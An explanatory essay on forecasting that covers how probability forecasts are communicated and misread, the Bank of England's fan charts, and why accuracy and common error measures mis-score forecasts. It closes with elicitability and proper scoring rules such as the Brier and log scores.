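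The way a probability is presented affects how much it helps the user. In one experiment, participants decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when given the probability of winds above 20 knots but far more when given the probability of winds below 20 knots, although either number can be worked out from the other. Joslyn's group also compared "10% chance" with "1 time in 10" and found that participants understood the percentage better, whereas earlier research had favoured frequencies.

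Ripberger and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, reviewed research on how messages with probabilities affect decisions about protection, and they update the review as new studies appear. They concluded that average people can understand and use probabilities, and that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them well. This conclusion is less useful to a forecaster whose format nobody has tested. It is also unclear how widely such findings apply, because Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found that most existing reviews of risk communication concerned health and leaned towards North American and European studies.

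### Misreading a chance of rain

According to Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, weather services rarely share their reliable probability forecasts with outside users, partly because they worry that lay people will find probabilities hard to understand. The best-known evidence for this worry comes from *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, in which Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and the next most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

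The two mistakes have different consequences. Someone who reads a 30% chance of rain as rain for 30% of the time believes that rain is certain. If the trader, the painter and the couple all make this mistake and need the whole day to be dry, they will all buy protection and spend 120. That is more than the 90 they would expect to lose after hearing "no rain", so a misunderstood probability can be worse than a point forecast.

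Reading a 30% chance of rain as rain over 30% of the area is often harmless. Murphy and Winkler had named this as a likely misreading three decades before. By their own definitions, though, the average chance of rain at a point in an area equals the share of the area that forecasters should expect to get wet. A trader who believes that rain will fall on 30% of the city, without knowing where, still faces a 30% chance at the stall and should make the same decision as under the correct reading. A courier who crosses the whole city would be misled, because rain somewhere on the route would seem almost certain.

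In both cases people understood the number but not the event it referred to. A forecaster could avoid this by writing "a 30% chance that some rain will fall at your location between noon and midnight". Point forecasts need the same care, since "rain tomorrow" also leaves out the place, the time of day and the amount.

### Rounding probabilities to words

Replacing a numerical probability with a term such as "unlikely" or "a fair chance" can discard useful information. Foreign policy analysts often use such terms on the grounds that a number would add arbitrary detail. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to coarser values that matched common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and compared how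 well the original and rounded forecasts predicted events. Rounding consistently made the forecasts worse, which suggests the extra detail was not arbitrary.

In the cost-loss model, rounding a probability to a category hurts users whose thresholds fall inside that category. Suppose "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%. The trader, with a threshold of 10%, should protect whatever the exact number is, and the couple, with a threshold of 70%, should not. The painter should protect at 44% but not at 22%, and can't tell from the word "unlikely" which to do. Any set of categories will have this problem for some users, and a forecaster who publishes to strangers can't set the boundaries to suit everyone.

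The test probably understates the harm, because a rounded number still has one meaning, while a reader of "unlikely" has to guess the range. Friedman and colleagues cite an account by the writer Peter Wyden of a General Gray, who helped plan the 1961 invasion of Cuba. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures instead of the words "a fair chance" in the report to President Kennedy. He considered the misreading of "fair" one of the key misunderstandings of the project.

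### When one number is enough

Raftery advocates probability forecasts, but he doesn't think every user should receive one. He says a single best temperature is often enough for a "low stakes user" who is choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt. Adding a range to a point forecast turns one number into three, which makes more work for the reader. He also suggests that some officials prefer a single number because it makes the forecaster easier to blame if things go wrong.

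His strongest example of a useful single number is the International Whaling Commission's quota for Inuit hunters of bowhead whales. The Commission wanted to let the hunt continue without shrinking the whale population, but nobody knew the replacement yield, the largest number of whales that hunters could take in a year without causing a decline. Until 1991 its scientists ran a population model with central, high and low assumptions and treated the spread of results as a rough range. That year its Scientific Committee rejected the method as statistically invalid. The range had no probability attached, so a quota based on it could be riskier than it seemed.

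Raftery and his colleagues then produced a full predictive distribution for the yield. The committee recommended the distribution's 5th percentile, the value with a 5% chance of being too high, as an upper limit on the quota. Policymakers focused on this number and largely ignored the rest. Over the next ten years the hunt continued and the whale population grew substantially.

The result has the form of a point forecast, but it had to be calculated from the distribution. The forecasters chose it to suit a particular decision, so it also differs from a best guess. This was possible because one body was making the decision and its members agreed to accept a 5% risk. The forecasters didn't need the costs and losses of the cost-loss model. The committee thought agreement on those could not be reached, because it would have meant weighing the death of a whale against the benefit to an Inuit community.

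In another of Raftery's cases, the decision-maker used more of the distribution. Raftery's own department, statistics at the University of Washington, had to decide each December how many funded places to offer graduate students, without knowing how many would accept. It had based its offers on expected numbers and was losing about four teaching posts a year to students from other departments. In 2010 Raftery calculated how likely the department was to lose different numbers of posts, depending on how many offers it made. With 20 offers, it was as likely to lose posts as to have too many students to fund. The chair made 23 offers, accepting a larger risk of having to find extra money, and the department funded everyone who came. It kept the method for the following years, though one good year is only weak evidence that the method works.

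Nobody in Raftery's five cases used the method that formal decision theory recommends, which is to write down the possible losses and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. He thinks this method works best when all the losses are in money, as they are for wind energy companies that promise to deliver power and pay penalties if there is too little wind. The cost-loss model is therefore more useful for explaining why probabilities have value than for describing how people use them.

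### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England made the most prominent recent retreat from published probabilities. It had issued its inflation forecasts as fan charts since the 1990s. A fan chart shows a central line surrounded by shaded bands that widen into the future, each with a stated probability of containing the outcome. After high inflation took the Bank by surprise, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) advised the Bank to drop the charts.

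Bernanke's two main complaints were that the probabilities were poorly founded and that hardly anyone used the charts. The Bank based the width of the bands on its past errors, and then its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, adjusted the width and tilt by judgment, with little or no analysis. He thought this conveyed "a false sense of precision". The charts for inflation, growth and unemployment also did not reflect how these move together. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts as communication, and the media rarely reproduced them.

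Bernanke proposed replacing the charts with a published record of past errors, a discussion of risks in words, and scenarios that show what would happen to the economy if, say, energy prices rose sharply. He did not recommend a return to point forecasts, and he also wanted the Bank to put less weight on its central forecast.

His complaint about communication is open to doubt. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, showed made-up inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, in formats that included a single line, a fan chart and a speedometer dial. The public found the single line easiest to understand, rating it 4.9 out of 7 against 4.1 for the fan chart, but about 80% could pick out the most likely value whatever the format. Half the public wrongly thought the single line showed little uncertainty, when it gives no information about uncertainty.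 Overall, the researchers judged fan charts best at conveying both the forecast and the uncertainty.

In a larger follow-up experiment, 1,600 people gave their own expectations for inflation after seeing either a point forecast or a fan chart. They then learned that the forecast had missed, and saw an updated one. At first, the point forecast kept people's expectations slightly closer to the central bank's. This matches an earlier laboratory study, *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020), which found that precise projections reduced disagreement and uncertainty among participants. After the miss, expectations drifted sharply away from the central bank's among people who had seen the point forecast, and much less among those who had seen a fan chart. People also tended to underestimate how uncertain inflation was, and the fan charts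 made their estimates more realistic.

The slight early advantage of point forecasts helps a central bank that wants the public to expect inflation near its target. It is less clearly useful to a household choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage, which would do better to know how wrong the forecast may be. One of the four researchers works at the Bank. Participants in these experiments were paid to read charts, so the results don't refute Bernanke's point that few people look at them in ordinary life.

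MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported on the day the review was published that the Bank would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. The Bank adopted the scenario approach in 2025, and in January 2026 it issued its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, on its past errors. In April 2026, when the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices highly uncertain, it published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, noted in *Central reservations* (2026) that the Bank had done this only once before in recent memory, at the start of the Covid pandemic. He also defended the fan chart, which the Bank no longer draws: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." By the November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank was publishing a central projection alongside two scenarios,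 one with higher inflation and one with weaker demand.

Other central banks have moved the same way, but the BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) describes them as using scenarios to complement fan charts. A firm can learn from a scenario how high inflation might go if energy prices jump, which helps it estimate its loss. To decide whether to pay for protection, the firm also needs to know how likely the jump is, and the overview of the Bank's November report gives no probability for either scenario. The whaling scientists had objected to high and low variants for the same reason. Taylor has suggested publishing scenarios with guidance on their probabilities. For example, he placed the most severe of the April scenarios at roughly the 95th percentile of the energy prices that traders then thought possible.

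## What goes wrong when single answers are scored

Many organisations still ask forecasters for single answers, and for events they usually score each forecaster by how often those answers were right. This can give a careful forecaster and a reckless one the same score, and can even rank an expert below someone who knows nothing about the subject.

### Accuracy and the 50% line

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two forecasters, Alice and Bob. An event has a 0.6 chance of happening, here meaning that 60% of a large set of similar questions resolve "yes". Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 1. Measuring their accuracy requires turning each probability into a single answer, and both become "yes". Alice and Bob are therefore both right 60% of the time, although Alice knew the chance exactly and Bob thought the event was certain.

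In general, if the chance is *p* and the forecaster's probability is *q*, the expected accuracy is

$$A = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } q > 0.5 \\ 1-p & \text{if } q < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The forecaster's number affects the result only through whether it is above or below 50%. Suppose Carol says 0.51 and Dan says 0.49 about the same events. Carol answers "yes" and has an expected accuracy of 60%, the same as Alice, while Dan has to answer "no" and is right only 40% of the time. Raising a forecast from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 20 percentage points of expected accuracy, but raising it any further, even to 1, adds nothing.

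The difference between Alice and Bob matters to anyone who acts on their forecasts. If a ticket pays a dollar when the event happens, Bob would buy it for 95 cents and lose 35 cents on average, while Alice would refuse to pay more than 60 cents. The Brier score separates them, at 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob. But a forecaster whose bonus depends on accuracy has no reason to work out whether a chance is 60% or 95%.

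Accuracy is a sound measure of how well a forecaster names the most likely outcome, but that may not be the answer a user needs. Gneiting (2017) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that the most likely outcome is always the best answer only if all mistakes are equally bad. With two outcomes, this follows from the cost-loss model, where unequal penalties move the threshold away from 50%. With more outcomes, the best answer may even be the least likely one. Suppose a storm has a 40% chance of being light, 25% of being moderate and 35% of being severe, and the penalty is 1 for each step between the forecast and the actual category. Forecasting "moderate" has an expected penalty of 0.75, compared with 0.95 for "light" and 1.05 for "severe". Gneiting cites textbook authors who doubted that mistakes are ever equally bad in practice, and he suggests that people who classify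 cases should work with probabilities instead.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

When an event is rare, almost every sensible probability lies on the same side of 50%, and accuracy becomes a very poor guide. The standard example dates from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps was running an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, he stated whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. In checking the results, he treated these statements as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combined them in one table:

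| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 cases (28 + 2,680), an accuracy of 96.6%. He published similar percentages for individual months and districts.

A month later, a letter in *Science* signed "G" pointed out that an "ignoramus" could predict no tornadoes for a whole season and be right 95% of the time. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that the writer was Grove Karl Gilbert, a government geologist, though nobody has confirmed it. Gilbert published a fuller reply under his own name in September. He began by saying that the forecasts showed encouraging progress (Halbert 2021, *Finley's Tornado Predictions*), but he objected that Finley had counted forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as if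 they were equally difficult. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right in 2,752 of the 2,803 cases, or 98.2%.

Gilbert added that this held for "each of the periods" in Finley's article. Finley's monthly counts, which Murphy reprints, allow a check:

| Forecasts | "Tornado" forecasts | Of which correct | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
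| March | 43 | 6 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April | 25 | 11 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, from 7 a.m. | 22 | 3 | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| May, from 3 p.m. | 10 | 8 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| All | 100 | 28 | 96.6% | 98.2% |

Finley beat the ignoramus on the afternoon forecasts in May, when eight of his ten tornado forecasts were correct. If Gilbert meant whole months, his claim holds, because Finley scored 96.9% on the two sets of May forecasts combined and the ignoramus scored 97.8%.

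Compared with never forecasting a tornado, each correct tornado forecast adds one right answer and each false alarm takes one away. Finley's 28 correct tornado forecasts and 72 false alarms left him 44 right answers behind. On the May afternoons, his eight correct tornado forecasts and two false alarms put him six ahead. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy should therefore forecast a tornado only when the chance is above 50%, and the chance is very rarely that high in one district over a few hours.

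Finley's forecasts were nonetheless informative. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian research centre, mistakenly puts the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit at roughly 45 to 1. The odds were 28 to 72, which is about 45 times the odds of a tornado after a "no tornado" forecast.

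The cost-loss model shows who could have used this information. Suppose a railway in each district could secure its wagons for 10 and would lose 100 if a tornado caught them unsecured. Over the whole experiment, railways that never took precautions would have lost 5,100. Railways that followed Finley would have spent 1,000 on precautions and lost 2,300 in the tornadoes he missed, a total of 3,300. By the same comparison, Finley's forecasts would have helped any user whose threshold lay between 0.9% and 28%. Yet a forecaster who never warned of a tornado would have scored higher on accuracy than Finley.

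Finley's original wording was closer to a probability than the version he scored. If "favourable" had meant a 28% chance of a tornado and "unfavourable" a 0.9% chance, his average Brier score would have been 0.0153. Lower scores are better, and this is 14% lower than the 0.0179 he would have got by always giving the base rate of 1.8%. The comparison somewhat favours Finley, because the two percentages come from the same outcomes used to score them. Still, his forecasts beat the base rate once they had reasonable probabilities attached, although as single answers they had scored worse than always predicting no tornado.

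### Other scores for yes-or-no forecasts

Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 easy cases, in which Finley forecast no tornado and none occurred. Finley was right in 28 of the remaining 123 cases, or 23%. Gilbert then allowed for luck. Someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random would be right about 1.8 times on average, and subtracting 1.8 from both the 28 and the 123 gives 22%.

In November 1884, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied by imagining that an infallible witness had answered some of the questions and an ignorant one had guessed the rest. He calculated that the infallible witness must have answered 52% of them to produce Finley's table. This is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (55%) minus the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm (2.6%).

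Both scores give zero to someone who never forecasts a tornado, which solves the problem of the ignoramus. But Peirce's score gives forecasters a different odd incentive, because one more tornado forecast raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate. To do well, a forecaster would have to forecast a tornado when the chance was only 2%, and 98% of such warnings would be false. Peirce's score moved the threshold for forecasting a tornado from 50% to the base rate of 1.8%, and neither threshold has any particular connection with what a warning costs or what a tornado destroys.

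Some later participants in the argument saw this. Nichols wrote in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary forecast, because the importance of the event counts as well as its likelihood. He also thought that stating how certain a forecast was would make it more valuable. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought it almost as impossible to find a perfect single number for the worth of a forecast as for the worth of a person or a nation. He recommended that weather services assess their own forecasts from full tables of predictions and outcomes, and give the public a short, direct statement with concrete examples. Murphy found that meteorologists had largely forgotten these papers and had reinvented several of the scores under new names.

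By then the army had given up forecasting tornadoes. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ordered an end to the practice in 1887, in the belief that the forecasts would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. That worry was understandable, since 72 of every 100 warnings were false alarms.

### Uninformed forecasters who win on average error

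Forecasts of a quantity are almost never exactly right, so judges measure how far they missed. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting simulated the daily value of a highly volatile asset and showed that an uninformed forecaster can win under this kind of scoring too. Each value *Y* is the square of a number *Z* drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the width of the curve changes from day to day. The curve's variance on day *t*, σ<sub>t</sub>² (the square of its standard deviation), is the sum of a fifth of the previous day's asset value, three quarters of the previous day's variance, and 0.05. A large value on one day therefore widens the curve for the next, so calm and turbulent periods alternate. The average of the possible values on a given day is σ<sub>t</sub>², and the long-run average is 1. Most values are small and a few are very large.

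Three people forecast this asset for 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the process works and how wide the curve is each day, and forecasts the true average, σ<sub>t</sub>². The optimist says 5 every day, and the pessimist says 0.05 every day. Gneiting compared their average errors on four common measures, where lower is better:

| Error measure | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
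| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Absolute percentage error (miss as a share of the outcome) | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 |
| Relative error (miss as a share of the forecast) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist wins narrowly on absolute error and by a wide margin on absolute percentage error, while the optimist wins on relative error. A company that chose a forecaster by any of the last three measures would hire someone who gives the same answer every day.

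### Why each measure favours a different answer

The statistician did badly because she gave the average when the judge was using a measure on which another number scores better. The rain forecast from the beginning gave a 70% chance of no rain and a 30% chance of 10 millimetres. A forecaster who believes this could reasonably answer 0 millimetres, the most likely amount, or 3 millimetres, the average.

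Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of no rain and a 30% chance of 10 units of rain, but must give a single answer. On days like this, "0" is exactly right 70% of the time and off by 10 the rest, for an average absolute error of 3. "3" is off by 3 on the dry days and by 7 on the wet ones, for an average of 4.2. With squared error, "3" does better, averaging 21 against 30 for "0". The forecaster's belief is the same in both cases, so which answer looks better depends only on the error measure.

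On squared error, the best answer is always the mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If the mean is *m*, the expected squared error of a forecast *x* is

$$E(Y-x)^2 = E(Y-m)^2 + (m-x)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when *x* equals *m*.

When forecasts are scored by absolute error, the best answer is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Raising a forecast slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, which stops being true at the median. In the rain example the median is zero. In Gneiting's simulation it is 0.455σ<sub>t</sub>², less than half of the mean that the statistician reported.

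Scoring by absolute percentage error, which measures the miss as a share of the outcome, pushes answers further down. Suppose a shop is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 coats next month. A forecast of 100 will be off by 100% if sales are 50 and by 33% if they are 150, an average of 67%. A forecast of 50 will be right half the time and off by 67% otherwise, an average of 33%. The manager therefore gets a better average score by forecasting 50. Under relative error, which measures the miss as a share of the forecast, the best forecast is 150.

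The absolute percentage error was the most common measure in three of the four surveys that Gneiting collected. He warned that this measure tends to encourage severe underforecasting and suggested that firms reconsider whether it suits them. A shop that ordered coats based on such forecasts would often run out.

Gneiting then gave the statistician a second chance. This time she knew the error measure in advance, and he renamed her "Mr. Bayes". For each measure, Mr. Bayes used the same knowledge of the process to work out the answer with the lowest expected error:

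| Error measure | Best answer in general | Best answer in the simulation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | σ<sub>t</sub>² | 5.07 |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.455σ<sub>t</sub>² | 0.86 |
| Absolute percentage error | A median that gives small values extra weight | As close to zero as possible | 1.00 |
| Relative error | A median that gives large values extra weight | 2.366σ<sub>t</sub>² | 0.75 |

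Mr. Bayes matches the statistician on squared error and beats all three forecasters on every other measure, but he does so by changing his forecast to suit the measure. On a day when σ<sub>t</sub>² is 1, his four forecasts of the same asset range from almost zero to 2.37. When scored on absolute percentage error, he forecasts 0.0000000001 every day. That forecast is useless to anyone who owns the asset, yet its average error of 1.00 is far lower than the pessimist's 14,000.

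The simulated asset is an extreme case because its possible values are so lopsided. If a forecaster's predictive distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the mean, the median and the most likely value are the same. Gneiting cites a result by the economist Clive Granger that this shared value is then the best answer on any measure that treats misses in both directions alike and is lowest for a perfect forecast. The predictive distribution for tomorrow's temperature is often close to this, so the choice between squared and absolute error matters little. The choice matters much more for rainfall, sales, costs, asset prices and casualties, which can't fall below zero but can be many times larger than usual.

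Someone who asks only for "your best prediction" leaves forecasters to choose which single number to report. The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, quoted by Gneiting, point out that some forecasters will give a mean and others a median or the most likely value. Still others will raise or lower their answers because they worry more about erring in one direction than the other. If a judge then ranks them all on one measure, a forecaster may rank lower because she interpreted the question differently.

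### Which summaries a judge can score fairly

A mean or a median condenses a whole predictive distribution into one number. Statisticians call a scoring function *consistent* for such a summary if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting it, whatever their distribution happens to be. If *t* is the value of the summary under the distribution *F*, then for every other forecast *x*

$$E_F[S(t,Y)] \le E_F[S(x,Y)]$$

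The function is *strictly* consistent if no other answer does equally well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median, provided the averages involved are finite. Consistency alone is a weak requirement. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, notes that a function that gives everyone the same score is consistent for any summary.

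A summary is *elicitable* if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. A judge can then ask for the summary, score the answers against what happened, and know that an honest, well-informed forecaster will score best in the long run.

Quantiles are elicitable too. The 75th percentile of tomorrow's bread sales is the number that sales have a 75% chance of staying below. To elicit it, a judge can deduct three points for each loaf the forecast falls short of sales and one point for each loaf it exceeds them. The argument for the median still applies, except that the forecaster keeps raising the number until the chance of higher sales falls to one in four. For a 5th percentile, like the limit on the whale hunt, the judge would deduct 19 times as many points for a forecast that was too high as for one that was too low by the same amount.

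The variance, which measures how spread out the possible values are, is not elicitable, because it violates a condition that Kent Osband derived in unpublished work in 1985. Suppose the same answer has the best expected score under each of two distributions. If a coin toss decides which distribution applies, any answer's expected score is the average of its two expected scores, so the same answer is still the best. An elicitable summary that has the same value under two distributions must therefore keep that value under any mixture of them. A quantity that is certain to be 0 has a variance of zero, as does one that is certain to be 10, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25.

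Banks have a similar problem with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 5%. Gneiting proved that it isn't elicitable, which he found disconcerting because it is popular in finance and he knew of no other clear way to compare forecasts of it. A judge can solve both problems by asking for two numbers. Brehmer explains that a judge can elicit the variance together with the mean, and describes a proof by Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel that a judge can elicit expected shortfall together with value at risk, the loss at which the worst days begin.

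### The most likely value

"What is most likely to happen?" may be the most natural request for a single answer. If the event has a fixed list of outcomes, a judge can score the replies fairly by accuracy. Accuracy is strictly consistent for the most likely outcome, since a forecaster is most likely to be right by naming it. It fails in the cases of Alice, Bob and Finley because the judge wanted to learn something other than which outcome each forecaster thought most likely.

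The same method fails for a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as temperature, because no forecast is right to every decimal place and everyone would score zero. If the judge accepted any forecast within one degree of the outcome, forecasters would do best by giving the midpoint of the two-degree interval with the highest probability, which can differ from the most likely value. A narrower margin reduces the difference but makes correct forecasts rarer, so the judge needs many more cases to tell forecasters apart.

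In 2010 Gneiting wrote that he didn't know whether any score would always make the most likely value a forecaster's best answer. Four years later Claudio Heinrich proved that none does if the forecaster's distribution may have any shape. The most likely value satisfies Osband's condition, so Heinrich needed a different argument. He used distributions with a very tall, narrow peak that contains almost no probability. The peak determines the most likely value, yet a judge might watch a million outcomes without seeing one near it.

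Few real forecasts look like this, and Heinrich himself later questioned how much his proof mattered in practice. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) therefore considered only smooth distributions with a single peak, and showed that even then no score is strictly consistent for the mode. Their proof starts with a distribution that is almost flat between two limits. Adding a slight bump on the left makes one value the most likely, and adding it on the right instead makes another value the most likely. As the bumps shrink, the two distributions become practically identical, so any forecast has nearly the same expected score under both. A strictly consistent score would have to favour the left value in one case and the right value in the other, however small the bumps. The proof shows that the two values must then receive equal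 scores, which contradicts strict consistency.

The most likely value also can't be recovered by asking for a small set of other well-behaved summaries and working it out from the answers, as Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler mention that the Bank of England's inflation report gave the mean, the median and the most likely value of its forecast. An outside judge could check the mean with squared error and the median with absolute error, but has no such score for the most likely value without further assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, for example, the judge can use squared error for the most likely value too.

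### How to ask for a point forecast

Gneiting proposes two ways to score point forecasts meaningfully. The judge can announce the scoring function beforehand, so forecasters can work out the best answer as Mr. Bayes did. Or the judge can name the summary they want, such as the mean or the 90th percentile, and use a scoring function that is consistent for it. The weather researchers Allan Murphy and Harald Daan had recommended giving forecasters a similar "directive" in 1985, but Gneiting found that few people had taken notice.

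Gneiting's advice also applies to organisations that use several error measures at once, as textbooks often recommend. He has no objection if all the measures are consistent for the same summary. But the US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including squared error and absolute percentage error. The best estimate on one of these is generally not the best on another, so Gneiting concluded that the Bureau's staff had "an impossible task". If a forecasting contest mixes measures in this way, he would let people enter a different forecast for each.

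Naming a summary is better when many people will use the forecast, because they need to know what the number means. Announcing a score works well when the score is the user's actual loss. Suppose a bakery loses £1 on each unsold loaf and £3 of profit on each loaf it could have sold but didn't bake. If it tells its forecaster this, the best answer is the 75th percentile of demand, and the bakery can bake exactly that number. That single figure is all the forecast needs to provide for this decision, and the bakery can judge the forecaster by the money lost.

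A point forecast is therefore sound when the forecaster knows which elicitable summary to give, the judge uses a score that is consistent for it, and the user needs that summary. A second bakery that gives its leftovers to a farmer and loses only 20p on each unsold loaf would need a higher percentile, and couldn't work it out from the 75th. A good record on the 75th percentile also doesn't show that the forecaster can judge the chance of an exceptionally busy day. To find the percentile, the forecaster needs some idea of how likely different levels of demand are, even if nobody asks to see it.

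If a yes-or-no event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its mean equals its probability, so a forecast of the mean leaves nothing out. For example, a 70% chance of rain gives a mean of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Asking for the mean and scoring it with squared error is therefore the same as asking for a probability and scoring it with the Brier score.

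## How proper scoring rules grade a probability

A forecaster might give an event a probability of 0.7, but the outcome is recorded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A judge therefore can't compare the forecast with the event's true probability, and needs a scoring rule to grade it against the outcome. Forecasters who want a good score will report whichever probability they expect to earn the best one.

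The obvious scoring rule, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, someone who says 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 1/6, or about 17%. Over the six equally likely outcomes, this scores 0.83 five times and 0.17 once, an average of 0.72. A forecaster who says 5% scores 0.95 five times and 0.05 once, an average of 0.80.

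In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects to earn

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

The expected score is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is 1 if *p* is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. The rule therefore rewards point forecasts even though the judge asks for probabilities. Alice, who said 0.6 about events with a 0.6 chance, would average 0.52 under this rule, while Bob, who said 1 about the same events, would average 0.60.

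### What makes a rule proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If *S*(*q*, *p*) is the expected score of someone who believes *p* and reports *q*, and higher scores are better, this means that

$$S(p,p) \ge S(q,p) \quad \text{for every } q$$

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *q* equals *p*. For rules under which lower scores are better, the inequality is reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) remark in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such rules should be called loss functions, but say they cannot change the custom.

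The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where lower is better. The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Any other report worsens the expected score by the square of its difference from the forecaster's belief.

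The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so the forecaster expects

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it. The expected score therefore rises until the reported probability reaches the believed probability, then falls.

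Both rules reverse the result for the die:

| Forecast of a six | Average probability given to the outcome | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

Proper scoring rules also separate Alice from Bob. Bob's expected Brier score of 0.40 is worse than Alice's 0.24 by exactly 0.4², the square of the amount by which he overstated the probability. Alice's expected log score is −0.67, while Bob's is minus infinity because he gave zero probability to something that happens 40% of the time. Carol, who said 0.51, and Dan, who said 0.49, differed by 20 percentage points in accuracy. Their expected Brier scores, 0.248 and 0.252, are close because their forecasts were close.

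Under a proper rule, forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe, even when that belief is wrong. If Alice had mistakenly thought the chance was 30%, she would have expected her best Brier score from saying 30%, but her actual average would have been 0.33. The rule therefore gives her a reason to report her belief honestly and a separate reason to make it more accurate.

### From Brier's paper to a general theory

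The Brier score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. He complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He thought probabilities offered a way to score forecasts without undesirably influencing the forecaster.

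Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2 instead of the 0 to 1 used here. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. On the 0 to 1 scale, they averaged 0.095. Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, the best possible score for a constant forecast. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself". Some colleagues criticised the method at first, which Brier attributed partly to their disappointment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

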